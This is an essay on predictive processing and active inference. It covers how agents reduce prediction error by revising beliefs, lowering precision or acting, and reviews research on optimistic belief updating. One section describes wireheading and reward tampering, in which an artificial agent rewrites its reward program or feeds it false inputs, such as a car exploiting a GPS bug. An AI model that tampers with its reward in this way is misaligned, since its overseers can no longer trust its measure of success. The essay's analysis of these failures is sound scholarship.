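# Reducing prediction error by changing beliefs and precision instead of the world

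## Three ways to remove a prediction error

A prediction error is the difference between what an agent's model predicts and what the agent observes. Prediction errors are central to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions that fail, giving reliable signals more weight than noisy ones. Machine learning also relies on prediction errors, since training algorithms adjust a neural network to reduce the difference between its output and the target.

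An agent can reduce a prediction error by acting on the world until the prediction comes true, by revising the prediction, or by deciding that the evidence is too unreliable to count for much. Honest learners revise predictions and discount evidence all the time. But a dieter who concludes that the bathroom scale is faulty removes the error whether or not the scale is faulty. People do this, and some artificial learners do something similar. It is hard to say whether this is one failure or several that look alike.

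### Models, beliefs and surprisal

An agent makes predictions using a generative model, its internal account of how states of the world cause its observations. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, define this model as a joint probability distribution over hidden states and their sensory consequences. In their example, an agent senses a heat source through temperature receptors. The warmth is the observation, and the temperature of the source is the hidden state, which the agent has to infer. The agent can use the model both to predict the warmth a source would produce and to guess the source's temperature from the warmth it senses.

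"Belief" in this literature means a probability distribution over some quantity, and an animal or a program can have one without being able to put it into words. The prior is the belief before new evidence comes in, and the posterior is the belief after the agent has taken the evidence into account. How far the evidence moves the belief depends on precision, the inverse of variance, which is how reliable the agent takes a signal or a belief to be. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a thermometer whose readings typically stray 2 degrees from the truth has a variance of 4 and a precision of 1/4.)

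Surprisal is the negative log probability of an observation under the agent's model. With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprisal of 4.6. Surprisal differs from the feeling of surprise. In *Surfing Uncertainty*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2016) imagines a magician who whips away a cover to reveal an elephant. The spectator is astonished, but once she has looked for a trunk and found one, "elephant" is the interpretation that best explains the input, and so the one with the least surprisal.

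Computing a surprisal exactly means summing over every state of the world that might have produced the observation, which is usually infeasible. The agent can instead compute free energy, which is never less than the surprisal. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) shows that free energy equals the surprisal plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the agent's current belief and the exact posterior. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So an agent that lowers its free energy by adjusting its belief moves that belief toward the posterior without calculating the posterior directly. The quality of the posterior depends on the agent's model, which includes the variances.

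The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a general theory of the brain on free energy, a quantity whose name comes from physics. Hermann von Helmholtz introduced one kind of free energy in thermodynamics and also proposed that perceivers match their sensations against internal models. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* recounts that he never connected the two ideas. Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel later connected them in a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine.

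### A cold room

Suppose an agent expects its room to be 22 degrees, with a variance of 4. Its thermometer, which has a variance of 1, reads 18 degrees, so the prediction error is 4 degrees.

If the agent revises its belief, it takes an average of 22 and 18, each weighted by its precision:

(22 × 1/4 + 18 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 18.8

The thermometer is four times as precise as the expectation, so the belief moves four fifths of the way to the reading. The belief's variance shrinks from 4 to 0.8 because the agent now has two sources of information instead of one.

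Bogacz shows how a few neuron-like units could do this without an averaging formula, using the example of a simple animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. Two pulls move the animal's guess, one toward the prior and one toward the senses, until they cancel. Each pull is an error divided by its variance. In this example, brightness equals the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3 and sees a brightness of 2, which alone would suggest a size of about 1.4. Its guess settles near 1.6. In the cold room, the pulls cancel at 18.8, where (22 − 18.8)/4 and (18.8 − 18)/1 both equal 0.8.

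Revising the belief reduces the error but does not eliminate it. The sum of the squared errors, each divided by its variance, is 16 if the agent believes the temperature is 22, all from disagreement with the thermometer, and 4 if it believes 18, all from disagreement with the prior. The sum reaches its minimum of 3.2 at 18.8. Free energy, which also accounts for the spread of the belief, falls from 10.0 under the prior to 2.40 under the posterior, leaving out a constant. This is the surprisal of the reading, so no belief about the room can lower free energy further while the variances stay fixed.

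An agent with a heater can also leave its expectation at 22 and warm the room until the thermometer reads 22. Active inference, which extends predictive processing by having action also make predictions come true, treats goals in general this way. Da Costa and colleagues build preferences into the model as observations that the agent considers likely. Perception then lowers free energy for observations already received, while planning lowers an "expected" free energy that scores each course of action by its predicted outcomes. The expectation of 22 is both a forecast and a target, and one may wonder why an agent that already forecasts 22 would turn on the heating.

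### Calling it noise

The third way is to lower the precision given to the error. Before it looks at the thermometer, the agent should expect a reading near 22 with a total variance V of 5, of which 4 comes from its uncertainty about the room and 1 from the instrument. The squared error is 16, so the weighted error, 16/V, is 3.2. If the agent now decides that V was really 16, the weighted error drops to 1. At a V of 100 it is 0.16, though the room is as cold as before.

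If the weighted error were the whole score, an agent could drive it to nothing by declaring everything noise. Surprisal has a second term that stands in the way. For a normal distribution and an error of 4 degrees,

surprisal = ½ (16/V + ln V) + a constant

where the constant is about 0.92 and makes no difference to any comparison. The ln V term is the price of vagueness: an agent that spreads its forecast over a wide range of temperatures can give only a little probability to any one of them. The figures below leave the constant out.

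| Total variance V | Weighted error of the one reading | Surprisal of the one reading | Average surprisal over many readings with a mean squared error of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.40 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 2.38 | 2.33 |

For a single reading, then, overstating the variance V helps. The best V is 16, exactly the squared error, and even an absurd V of 100, which implies that readings routinely land ten degrees from the forecast, does slightly better than the accurate value of 5. Over many readings whose squared errors average 5, overstating V gives a worse result than using the accurate value.

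Bogacz derives the general rule that an estimated variance settles around the mean squared error. He also recommends that an agent let its belief about the room settle fully after each observation but change its variances only a little, because the aim is to reduce average surprisal across all observations, not just the latest one. An agent that fully adjusted its precision after each reading could dismiss any prediction error as noise.

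The long run offers less protection than the table suggests. Suppose the room stays at 18, but the agent will not move its expectation from 22. Readings that scatter around 18 with a variance of 1 have a mean squared error of 17 around 22. The best V is then 17, which gives an average surprisal of 1.92, compared with 0.50 for an agent that had moved its expectation to 18. But as long as the agent keeps its belief fixed, it can do no better than treat the error as noise, and more data will not change that. Neural networks that learn by the same formula can do much the same, raising the variance instead of correcting the prediction.

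The agent's belief also depends on where the extra variance goes. A V of 16 could mean that the thermometer's variance is 12 or that the prior's is 15. In the first case, the agent believes the temperature is 21 degrees, which is close to what it expected. In the second, it believes 18.25, which is closer to the reading than the honest agent's belief. The surprisal of the reading is 1.89 in both cases.

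### Who checks the precision?

According to Clark, brains constantly adjust precision, and attention is the everyday way they do it. He discusses an experiment in which Carrasco, Ling and Read had people fix their eyes on a central spot with a striped pattern on either side. When a cue drew their attention to one side, a pattern there with 70% contrast looked the same as an unattended pattern with 82%. Clark thinks the cue leads the brain to expect a precise signal from that side, so it gives errors there extra weight and overestimates the contrast. Block and Siegel doubt that predictive processing can explain the result. If Clark is right, a change in precision can make perception less accurate even when the person has no motive to misperceive.

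An agent is badly placed to check any of this. Clark borrows an example from Adams and colleagues in which a car's temperature warning light is too sensitive. The driver takes the car to a garage, the mechanics find no fault, and the light keeps flashing. The driver begins to suspect the garage, and then the guidebook that recommended it. Each step is reasonable for someone who trusts the light. A second light to warn of faults in the first would not help, because the driver would then have to decide which light to believe. An agent has to trust something without checking it, and misplaced trust is hard to correct by reasoning because it affects how the agent weighs all further evidence. Clark has psychosis in mind, and clinical researchers have built theories of delusion on the same idea.

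### Learning and distortion

Revising a belief or a precision is not suspect in itself. If someone has dropped the thermometer, a V of 16 may be right, and an agent that adopts it has learned something. The agent making excuses does the same arithmetic, but its thermometer isn't damaged.

Revising beliefs and precision is ordinary learning when it makes the agent more accurate, both in its estimates and in its confidence in them. It is self-directed error reduction when the agent lowers its error by altering its own beliefs, precision or attention without becoming more accurate. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the error on the reading in question, such as readings from a second thermometer or from next week.

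Accuracy here has to mean accuracy over the range of situations an agent meets, or far too much will count as distortion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. Clark, following the psychologist Gary Lupyan, argues that the visual system is minimizing error globally. Across all the scenes in which it has judged lengths, "unequal" is the best guess for input like this, and a system that gave up the guess to get one drawing right would misjudge many ordinary scenes. Weiss and colleagues came to a similar view of motion illusions in 2002, when they found that an optimal estimator working from noisy input makes many of the same errors. People who see these illusions are wrong, but their visual systems are not reducing prediction error at the expense of overall accuracy.

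### The dark room

An older worry about error-minimizing agents is easy to confuse with this one. Critics ask why an agent that aims only to avoid surprise doesn't shut itself in a dark, quiet room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the objection again in a recent book, and a review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives the usual answer, that surprisal is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states this formally: the agent minimizes H[S|m], its long-run average surprisal given its own model m, not H[S], the unpredictability of its surroundings. An animal whose model predicts that it will eat and drink at intervals would therefore have high surprisal during a long stay in a dark room.

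Clark accepts this for hunger and thirst, though he is uneasy about calling a body's needs "expectations". He thinks the attraction of novelty needs further explanation. He cites Kidd and colleagues, who found that seven- and eight-month-old infants were most likely to look away from sequences of events that were either very predictable or very unpredictable.

The agent in the dark room is not deceiving itself, because it predicts darkness and gets darkness. In the cold room example, the equivalent would be for the agent to move to a cellar where the temperature never changes. It might live poorly there, but its beliefs about the cellar would be true and its confidence in them would be justified.

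### Wireheading and reward tampering

Action can also remove the error without fixing the underlying problem. The agent in the cold room might close its hand around the thermometer until it reads 22. This acts on the world and removes the error, but the room is still at 18. Researchers who study artificial agents have names for this behavior, although they usually study reinforcement learning agents, which learn to maximize a number called reward rather than to reduce prediction error.

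Wireheading is gaining reward by taking control of the signal that measures success instead of doing the task. The term goes back to experiments reported in 1954 by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively pressed a button to stimulate themselves. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the rats even forgot to eat and sleep. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which is exploiting any flaw in how designers specify a reward. In other cases of reward hacking, the measure often works as designed but captures the designers' goal badly, whereas in wireheading the agent interferes with the measurement itself.

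Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that computes its reward or with the process that supplies information for that computation. The agent can tamper with the reward function by rewriting the program that computes its reward, or it can feed that program false inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving after it discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination. The hand around the thermometer also produces a false input. An agent that finds an unintended way to score well without interfering with the reward process is not tampering. The older term "wireheading" is used more loosely. Everitt and colleagues apply it mainly to interference with the reward program or its output, while Africa and Ting also apply it to interference with the observations on which the reward depends.

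A rat pressing the button need not have any false beliefs, and could know perfectly well where the food is. This differs from an agent that convinces itself the room is warm, which removes the error entirely through a false belief. An agent that warms its thermometer and then forgets why the reading rose has both a false belief and a misleading instrument.

### What to ask of each case

To compare such different cases in people and machines, we need to ask the same four questions about each. What does the agent change? Which score improves? Does the error return later? Do we need to attribute a wish to the agent to explain its behavior?

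An agent that blames its thermometer raises its estimate of the noise, V, which lowers the surprisal of a single reading. This explanation becomes harder to maintain as more readings come in, unless the agent also refuses to change its expectation, in which case it can blame the thermometer indefinitely. The agent has no preference for a warm room, and minimizing 16/V + ln V is enough to explain its behavior.

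By contrast, a landlord who has turned down the boiler and blames the tenant's thermometer holds a motivated belief, one shaped by what he wants to be true. He may revise his estimate of the thermometer's noise by exactly as much as the agent did, but any explanation of why he doubts this thermometer and not the one in his own flat must include his interest in a lower heating bill.

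## What stops an error-minimizing agent from believing its goals are already met

In active inference a goal is a prediction, and the quickest way to satisfy a prediction is to believe it has already come true. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, use the example of someone who wants coffee. She predicts that she is holding a hot cup, but her hand is empty. To remove this prediction error, she searches the cupboards and boils water until she can see and feel the cup. This is called self-evidencing because she seeks out observations that count as evidence for her own model, in which she is a person who drinks coffee. Fisher and Hohwy accept Friston's conclusion that all thinking is "wishful" in this sense. They mean it neutrally, since an agent that predicts misery and seeks it out is also thinking wishfully.

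But making coffee takes effort. It would be easier for her to remove the error by no longer predicting coffee, or by concluding that the cup is already in her hand.

An agent that treated its goal as an ordinary prior would already be partway to falsely believing the goal was met. The agent in the cold room expected 22 degrees, read 18 and settled on 18.8. The extra 0.8 degrees was good statistics if 22 was a forecast, but wishful thinking if 22 was only what the agent wanted. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) simulates an agent that wants a temperature of 4, starts where it is 20, and has equal confidence in its senses and its internal model. At first it cannot act, so it lowers its free energy by inference alone. By the averaging rule from the cold room, it would come to believe that the temperature was 12. Once it can act, it moves until its senses register 4.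 Its belief then matches both its desire and the actual temperature, but only because it could reach somewhere colder.

### Keeping the goal out of perception

Researchers now usually avoid this compromise by putting the preference only into expected free energy, the score for plans, and keeping it out of the free energy that governs perception. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, maps the arrangement onto the everyday division between belief and desire: posteriors over hidden states are the beliefs, and prior preferences over observations are the desires. (Whether desires really reduce to predictions is a separate dispute.)

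The most important part of expected free energy here is risk. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) defines risk as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the states an agent expects a plan to produce and the states it prefers. Other terms reward plans that would teach the agent something, but the example below leaves them out.

Suppose the coffee drinker's preferences give coffee a probability of 0.9. She expects coffee with a probability of 0.01 if she stays at her desk and 0.8 if she goes to the kitchen.

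risk of staying = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.9) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.1) = 2.22

risk of going = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04

Active inference agents turn such scores into probabilities of choosing each plan, and under the simplest version of the rule she goes to the kitchen about nine times in ten. Imagining a cup in her hand would not help. The free energy she minimizes when she looks at her hand does not include the preference, so believing the cup was there would only increase it. She cannot drop the preference either, because nothing in the scheme updates it. According to Torresan and colleagues, designers must specify preferences in advance, since active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do.

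Minimizing separate free energies for perception and action stops an agent from believing its goals are already met, but it explains less than it seems to, because part of the theory's appeal was that a single quantity would govern both. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* points out that in the most popular formulation, expected free energy itself depends on the agent's beliefs about states. An agent that minimized a single total could therefore lower it by adjusting those beliefs as well as its plans. Researchers mostly ignore this dependence and have the agent minimize one free energy over states and a different one over actions. The paper describes this as a design choice that does not follow from the mathematics, and its simulations show that the choice can change behavior considerably even in simple grid worlds. An engineer can therefore build an agent that does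 not mistake the states it wants for the state it is in, but experiments would have to test whether brains keep the two apart in the same way.

Preferences can still influence beliefs. Torresan and colleagues simulate agents that have no record of their own actions and must infer which plan they have been following. The formula for this inference includes expected free energy, so partway through a task the agent is biased toward believing it has been following a plan that leads where it wants to go. Clear observations can override this bias, and in these simulations the agents could see exactly where they were.

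A more serious gap is that the agent predicts a plan's results using its own model. If the coffee drinker believed that coffee would arrive at her desk without her doing anything, staying would score as well as going to get it. Torresan and colleagues accept that minimizing risk achieves the goal only to the extent that the agent accurately predicts where it will end up. The coffee drinker can correct a false belief about the present by looking at her hand, but she has to wait to find out whether a forecast is false.

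### "Bridled by reality"

Fisher and Hohwy conclude that wishful thinking is "bridled by reality". They concede that a self-evidencing agent aims at observations that cohere with its beliefs and has no direct concern with truth. In principle, all of its beliefs could be false and still fit together perfectly, as they would for a brain in a vat receiving fake input from a scientist. Outside such scenarios, however, an agent that wishes for coffee where there is none still has prediction error. If coffee becomes dangerous to obtain (they imagine "coffee bean wars"), an agent that insists on it comes to ruin.

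Fisher and Hohwy then argue for true beliefs using the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that it would be a miracle if a scientific theory kept making successful predictions without tracking the truth to some degree. Similarly, if there were no cupboards, cups or coffee, it would be a miracle if the coffee drinker regularly tasted coffee by acting on a belief in them. An agent that keeps getting what it predicts must therefore have a model that at least partly resembles the process that generates its observations.

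The qualifier "at least in part" is important because success supports only the beliefs it depended on, and a person can hold many others alongside them. Fisher and Hohwy mention someone who enjoys coffee made with boiling water because she falsely believes that water temperature makes no difference to the taste. Each cup gives her more evidence that a kettle is useful for making coffee, but she can't test her belief about temperature until she tries cooler water, which she has no reason to do.

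Delay also weakens the argument. Fisher and Hohwy give the example of a person who overestimates her talent for professional sport, a dream they expect reality to crush "soon enough". How soon depends on the evidence. Suppose she starts with odds of 99 to 1 that she has the talent, and each season's results are twice as likely for someone without it as for someone with it. An ideal Bayesian would need seven seasons before the odds fell below even. She may have turned down other careers in that time, despite making no error of reasoning.

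She may also choose to enter only minor events, where talented and untalented athletes get much the same results, and so keep the odds at 99 to 1 for as long as she likes. Fisher and Hohwy recognize that an agent often does better, by its own measure, when it acts to confirm a biased belief about the future than when it looks for evidence that might overturn it, because straying from its preferences adds risk. They expect agents to have "as many biases as reality allows at any given time".

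An agent's preferences can keep some of its beliefs from changing even if it doesn't deliberately avoid bad news. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports simulations of agents with bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. An agent whose preferences commit it to relieving one need visits a narrower range of bodily states, and its beliefs about the states it rarely visits stay close to where they started. The preference affects what the agent learns by changing which states it visits, and is not part of the learning rule.

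Torresan and colleagues found a similar drawback in a three-by-three grid, where agents had to get from one corner to the opposite one. All ten agents with a firm goal for every step succeeded from the eighth episode onward, but they kept to one route and learned less about how the grid worked. Agents with only a final goal failed more often but eventually discovered all six shortest routes.

Evidence is good at stopping an agent that wants coffee from believing it already has some, because the signs that it doesn't are immediate and hard to miss. Evidence should be much less effective against a belief such as "I am a good judge of character", which people can go for years without really testing.

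### Ignoring the evidence that one is not moving

According to active inference, to move, an agent must briefly underweight evidence that its goal is unmet, even though the discussion so far has suggested that it should always give such evidence proper weight.

According to this account, the brain moves the body by predicting the sensations that a movement would cause, not by sending commands to the muscles. Reflexes in the spinal cord then contract the muscles until the sensations match. Suppose a man wants to pick up a pencil. His brain predicts the feel of an outstretched arm, but his joints and muscles signal that the arm is at rest. If his brain gave these signals their proper weight, it would correct the prediction and the arm would stay where it was. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, argues that the brain therefore lowers its estimate of the signals'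 precision just before a movement, however reliable they actually are. The prediction then lasts long enough for the reflexes to fulfill it. In the spinal cord, the error between predicted and actual sensations needs high precision, because there it drives the muscles. When the man only imagines reaching for the pencil, the error's precision there is low and his arm stays still.

Wiese regards the lowered precision estimate as false but useful. Its usefulness depends on the error, since correcting the estimate would leave the man unable to move. A watch that loses a few seconds a day, by contrast, would be more useful if it were corrected. Clark objected that if attention consists in optimizing precision, the estimate must be optimal in some sense, so it is unclear why it should count as a misrepresentation. Wiese answers that it is optimal for getting the arm to move but still wrong about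 how noisy the signals are.

Some evidence comes from an experiment by Shergill and colleagues (2003), who asked people to reproduce a force applied to them. People pressed too hard with a finger but were more accurate when they used a joystick to control a robot that did the pressing. Wiese's explanation is that the brain gives less weight to touch during a person's own movements, so people have to press harder before they are confident they have matched the force. People with schizophrenia show less of this effect and do better at the task. Brown and colleagues (2013) simulated an agent that did not discount its senses and moved by placing extra confidence in its predictions instead. It judged the force more accurately but inferred that something outside it was pushing back.

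The main rival explanation is that the brain predicts the effects of its own movements well, so those effects produce little error and feel weak. A 1999 study by Blakemore and colleagues seemed to support this. People could tickle themselves more effectively when a robot disturbed or delayed their movements, which made the touch harder to predict. But when Van Doorn and colleagues (2015) kept people unaware of the disturbances, the disturbances did not change how ticklish the touch felt. This counts against predictability as the whole explanation and suggests that attention plays a part, but it does not directly show that the brain misestimates precision. Wiese argues for misestimation by inference to the best explanation. Using it to explain the 1999 result requires an extra assumption about how people represent the robot, which Wiese admits may need further validation.

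If Wiese is right, people routinely discount good evidence to keep a prediction that is false at the time. This does little harm because reflexes soon make the prediction true. But if a coffee drinker discounted the sight of her empty hand in the same way, no reflex would put a cup in it.

### Being unsure what one wants

*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, a post published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, argues that fixed preferences also describe people poorly, because people often don't know what they want. It asks what keeps an agent from swapping its real goals for internal criteria that are easier to satisfy, and calls this swap internal reward-hacking. In the extreme version, an agent feeds its own sensors a simulation of success. One answer is that evolution gave agents good priors and made them permanent. The post presents this answer as elegant but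 incomplete, because it treats agents as uncertain about the world but never about their own preferences.

The post proposes that such uncertainty protects people. Alice wants to be successful, but she can monitor only her own sense of success. A rejection from a prestigious university would lower it, so she applies to a worse one that is sure to take her. Suppose she also feels guilty because a friend might think that only a loser would avoid the risk. The guilt may push her to apply to the better university, which lowers her expected sense of success but improves her chances of actually succeeding. In this model, Alice draws each decision from one of several competing sets of preferences, which hedges against her favorite set being a bad one.

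The mechanism is plausible, though the post offers only a thought experiment and leaves the formal work for later. Competing preferences also protect an agent only if it can't satisfy all of them by changing its beliefs. The example happens to meet this condition, but Alice's other preference, to see herself as someone her friend thinks is successful, is also about her own mind. If she can persuade herself that the friend will admire a sensible choice, that belief satisfies both preferences and the conflict disappears.

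A commenter replied that the post misdescribes the theory, because active inference fixes only the "deepest" priors, such as those for body temperature. In the commenter's account, a hierarchy of other predictions sits above these priors. Slow-changing predictions behave more like preferences, while fast-changing ones, close to the senses, behave more like beliefs. Agents therefore have fixed expectations about the states they need to stay alive, but not about how to reach them. Another commenter thought that people do reward-hack themselves quite a bit. The post's author agreed, but said the puzzle was why they don't do it "literally to death".

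The hierarchy is a reasonable answer to that puzzle, since no one can revise away a need for water for very long. But it doesn't prevent Alice from deceiving herself, because her idea of success is well above the fixed priors, among the preferences that can change. The same is true of most things people deceive themselves about.

### Learning to want what happens

The post's author explains in a footnote that theorists fix preferences because an agent that updated them would gradually come to prefer whatever was likely, whether or not it was good for the agent. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) distinguishes rewards, which belong to outcomes, from preferences, which belong to an agent's beliefs. If a preference is a kind of belief, an agent can learn it from experience.

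The usual method is for the agent to count how often each outcome occurs and prefer each one in proportion to its count. Suppose the coffee drinker starts with a count of 9 for coffee and 1 for no coffee, which gives the preference of 0.9 used earlier. Then the shops run out, and she goes 90 mornings without coffee. The counts are now 9 and 91, so her preference for coffee is 0.09, and the risk of staying at her desk has fallen from 2.22 to 0.06. When the shops restock and the kitchen again offers coffee with a probability of 0.8, the risk of going there is 1.44, up from 0.04, so she stays at her desk.

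Simulated agents have done much the same. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) used a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a Frisbee without falling into a hole. The agents started with no preferences and learned them by tallying what they observed. Some fell into a hole first, could not get out, and kept observing themselves there until they preferred it. Others found the Frisbee first and came to prefer that. When agents learned about the lake and their own preferences together, they explored at first, but after five trials they headed straight for the hole. The paper describes such an agent as concluding that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". It counts this as a success because the theory requires only that an agent settle into a consistent way of behaving.

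How far an agent's preferences drift depends on how stable its surroundings are. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on a larger lake. When the lake stayed the same, agents developed confident preferences and kept to a small part of it. When the researchers kept rearranging the tiles, the agents stayed unsure of their preferences and continued exploring. Bad conditions should therefore reshape an agent's preferences most when they are also unchanging.

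The coffee drinker at her desk has removed her prediction error without believing anything false. She knows her hand is empty and trusts her eyes as much as before. If her preference is a forecast of her mornings, it became more accurate during the shortage, so this isn't self-directed error reduction, and she is more like the agent in the dark room. We can say something has gone wrong only by appealing to what she used to want or what is good for her. The change hardly matters with coffee, but an agent that learned to prefer thirst in the same way would soon die.

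## People who learn more from good news than from bad

A woman who wonders whether she will get cancer in the next thirty years can only find out how common cancer is among people like her and revise her forecast. Many people seem to revise more when the figure is better than they expected than when it is worse. If so, they keep some of the optimism that, in Fisher and Hohwy's phrase, reality allows. But psychologists have argued for years over whether this difference is real or a statistical artifact of the experiments.

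### Eighty misfortunes

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked people in a brain scanner to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, a screen showed the average probability for someone in similar circumstances, and participants later estimated their own chances again. The average counted as good news if it was lower than the person's first estimate and bad news if it was higher.

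The paper illustrates the pattern with cancer, for which the average risk was 30%. Someone who first estimates 40% lowers her estimate to 31%, nine tenths of the way to the average. Someone who first estimates 10% raises hers only to 14%, one fifth of the way. By the averaging rule from the cold room, the first person treats the average as nine times as precise as her own estimate, while the second treats the same figure as only a quarter as precise as hers.

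The measured difference was smaller than in this illustration. For each extra percentage point of error, the 19 participants, aged 19 to 27, revised their estimates by an extra 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 after bad news. All 19 showed the asymmetry on this measure, and 15 also revised by more points on average after good news. Participants remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting can't explain the asymmetry. In half the trials, the researchers asked for the chance that an event would not happen, in case the asymmetry came from people treating large and small numbers differently.

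The scans pointed to a possible mechanism. In part of the right frontal cortex, activity during bad-news trials fell as the error grew, and this relationship was weaker in people who scored high on a questionnaire about general optimism. That comparison was between groups of 11 and 8 people. *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs* reports three later experiments in which general optimism did not predict how people revised beliefs about themselves, and suggests that the 2011 result may be partly due to splitting participants into high and low scorers.

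Sharot and colleagues think that people are motivated to take the most rewarding view of their future, and that this motive weakens the effect of unwelcome errors. If so, the participants' estimates are motivated beliefs. The researchers add that wishes may influence estimates more than usual in this task because the misfortunes are hypothetical. They don't know whether the same would happen with outcomes people actually experience.

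### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argue that the whole pattern is a statistical artifact. The task asks people about their own risk but then tells them the average person's, and they may have good reason to think theirs is different.

Suppose a woman puts her own chance of being robbed at 10% and the average person's at 40%, perhaps because she lives in a quiet village. She then learns that the average is 30%. Shah and colleagues compare people with a Bayesian who keeps her private reasons and replaces only the average. The calculation uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

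likelihood ratio = odds of her own risk / odds of her estimated average

new odds of her own risk = odds of the true average × likelihood ratio

Her likelihood ratio is 1/6, so her estimate of her own risk should fall from 10% to 6.7%. Robbery is rarer than she thought, and she has responded sensibly to good news. The original scoring, though, counts 30% as bad news because it is higher than 10%, so she seems to have moved in the wrong direction.

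Sorting the news by people's estimates of the average fixes this error but leaves another. Suppose the true average is 30%, and one person guesses 40% while another guesses 20%. If both have the same likelihood ratio, they should revise their estimates of their own risk as follows.

| Likelihood ratio | Guessed an average of 40% (good news) | Guessed an average of 20% (bad news) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.0% to 17.6%, down 7.4 | 11.1% to 17.6%, up 6.5 |
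| 1 | 40% to 30%, down 10 | 20% to 30%, up 10 |
| 2 | 57.1% to 46.2%, down 11.0 | 33.3% to 46.2%, up 12.8 |

Even people who follow Bayes' rule exactly will seem to learn more from good news if they think they are safer than average, and more from bad news if they think they are at greater risk. Shah and colleagues concluded that no robust test of optimistic updating existed. They applied several imperfect analyses to five experiments of their own and found no evidence of optimistic updating.

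### Likelihood ratios and lopsided scales

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that real participants don't resemble the unbiased agents who produce the artifact. Two earlier studies had asked people to estimate the average risk as well as their own, and the asymmetry remained when researchers used people's estimates of the average risk to sort the news into good and bad. One of these studies, *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), also gave the critics some support. It found that people revised their estimates of the population's risk asymmetrically too, but their priors were enough to explain this, and only the asymmetry about their own risk held up.

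In their 2017 reply, Garrett and Sharot also dispute the likelihood ratios. Shah and colleagues had simulated 52 Bayesian agents and given 93% of them a ratio below 1, with an average of 0.70. Garrett and Sharot calculated an average of 1.12 from their own participants, which was not significantly different from 1, and cite an independent group that found 1.55. With ratios like these, a Bayesian should show either no asymmetry or a pessimistic one. But averaging ratios skews the result upward. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal and opposite departures from the average risk, yet their mean is 1.25 rather than 1. A mean of 1.12 could therefore come from a group that mostly thought their risk was a little below average.

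Comparing each person with a Bayesian who has the same starting estimates avoids this problem. In Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, 27 participants revised their estimates about 1.1 percentage points more after good news than after bad, whereas the Bayesians would have revised about 0.9 points less. The participants revised less than the Bayesians in both cases, by 3.5 points after good news and 5.5 after bad. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also finds that people generally revise too little, which psychologists call conservatism. Conservatism alone would not favor good news, so the evidence for optimism is the 2-point difference between the two shortfalls. This difference is modest, but the artifact that Shah and colleagues describe would have made these participants revise more after bad news than after good.

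The two sides also disagree about pleasant events. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* points out that the critics' argument predicts that people will look pessimistic about rare good events. Lowering an estimate after learning that an event is rarer than expected looks like optimism when the event is cancer, but it counts as learning from bad news when the event is a good one. Shah and colleagues reported this reversal.

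Garrett and Sharot attribute this result to the choice of events. Reliable statistics exist for lung cancer but not for attending a friend's birthday party, so Shah and colleagues made up the figures for pleasant events. Most of their figures were low, for both good and bad events. Suppose the true figure is 30% and people guess at random between 0 and 100. Those who guess too high are wrong by 35 points on average, and those who guess too low by 15. If everyone then moves halfway to the truth, the first group revises by 17.5 points and the second by 7.5, even though nobody is biased. Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments along these lines using Shah and colleagues' figures, and every one produced apparent optimism about bad events and pessimism about good ones. When they used figures centered on the middle of the scale, a significant difference appeared in only 5% of simulations.

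They then ran a new experiment with centered figures. They surveyed 227 people to find out how often 54 everyday events happen in a month, and asked another 142 people to estimate their own chances for the coming month. For unpleasant events, people revised their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, the averages were 8.7 and 7.8. The reversal had disappeared, but the optimism about pleasant events was slight.

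### Buying laundry detergent

If the asymmetry comes from the statistics of the task, it should also appear when people don't care about the outcome. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Optimism where there is none*, using events that participants rated as neutral, in four experiments with 500 people in total. They report that people revised their estimates more after learning that they had overestimated the likelihood of a neutral event than after learning that they had underestimated it, which wishful thinking can hardly explain.

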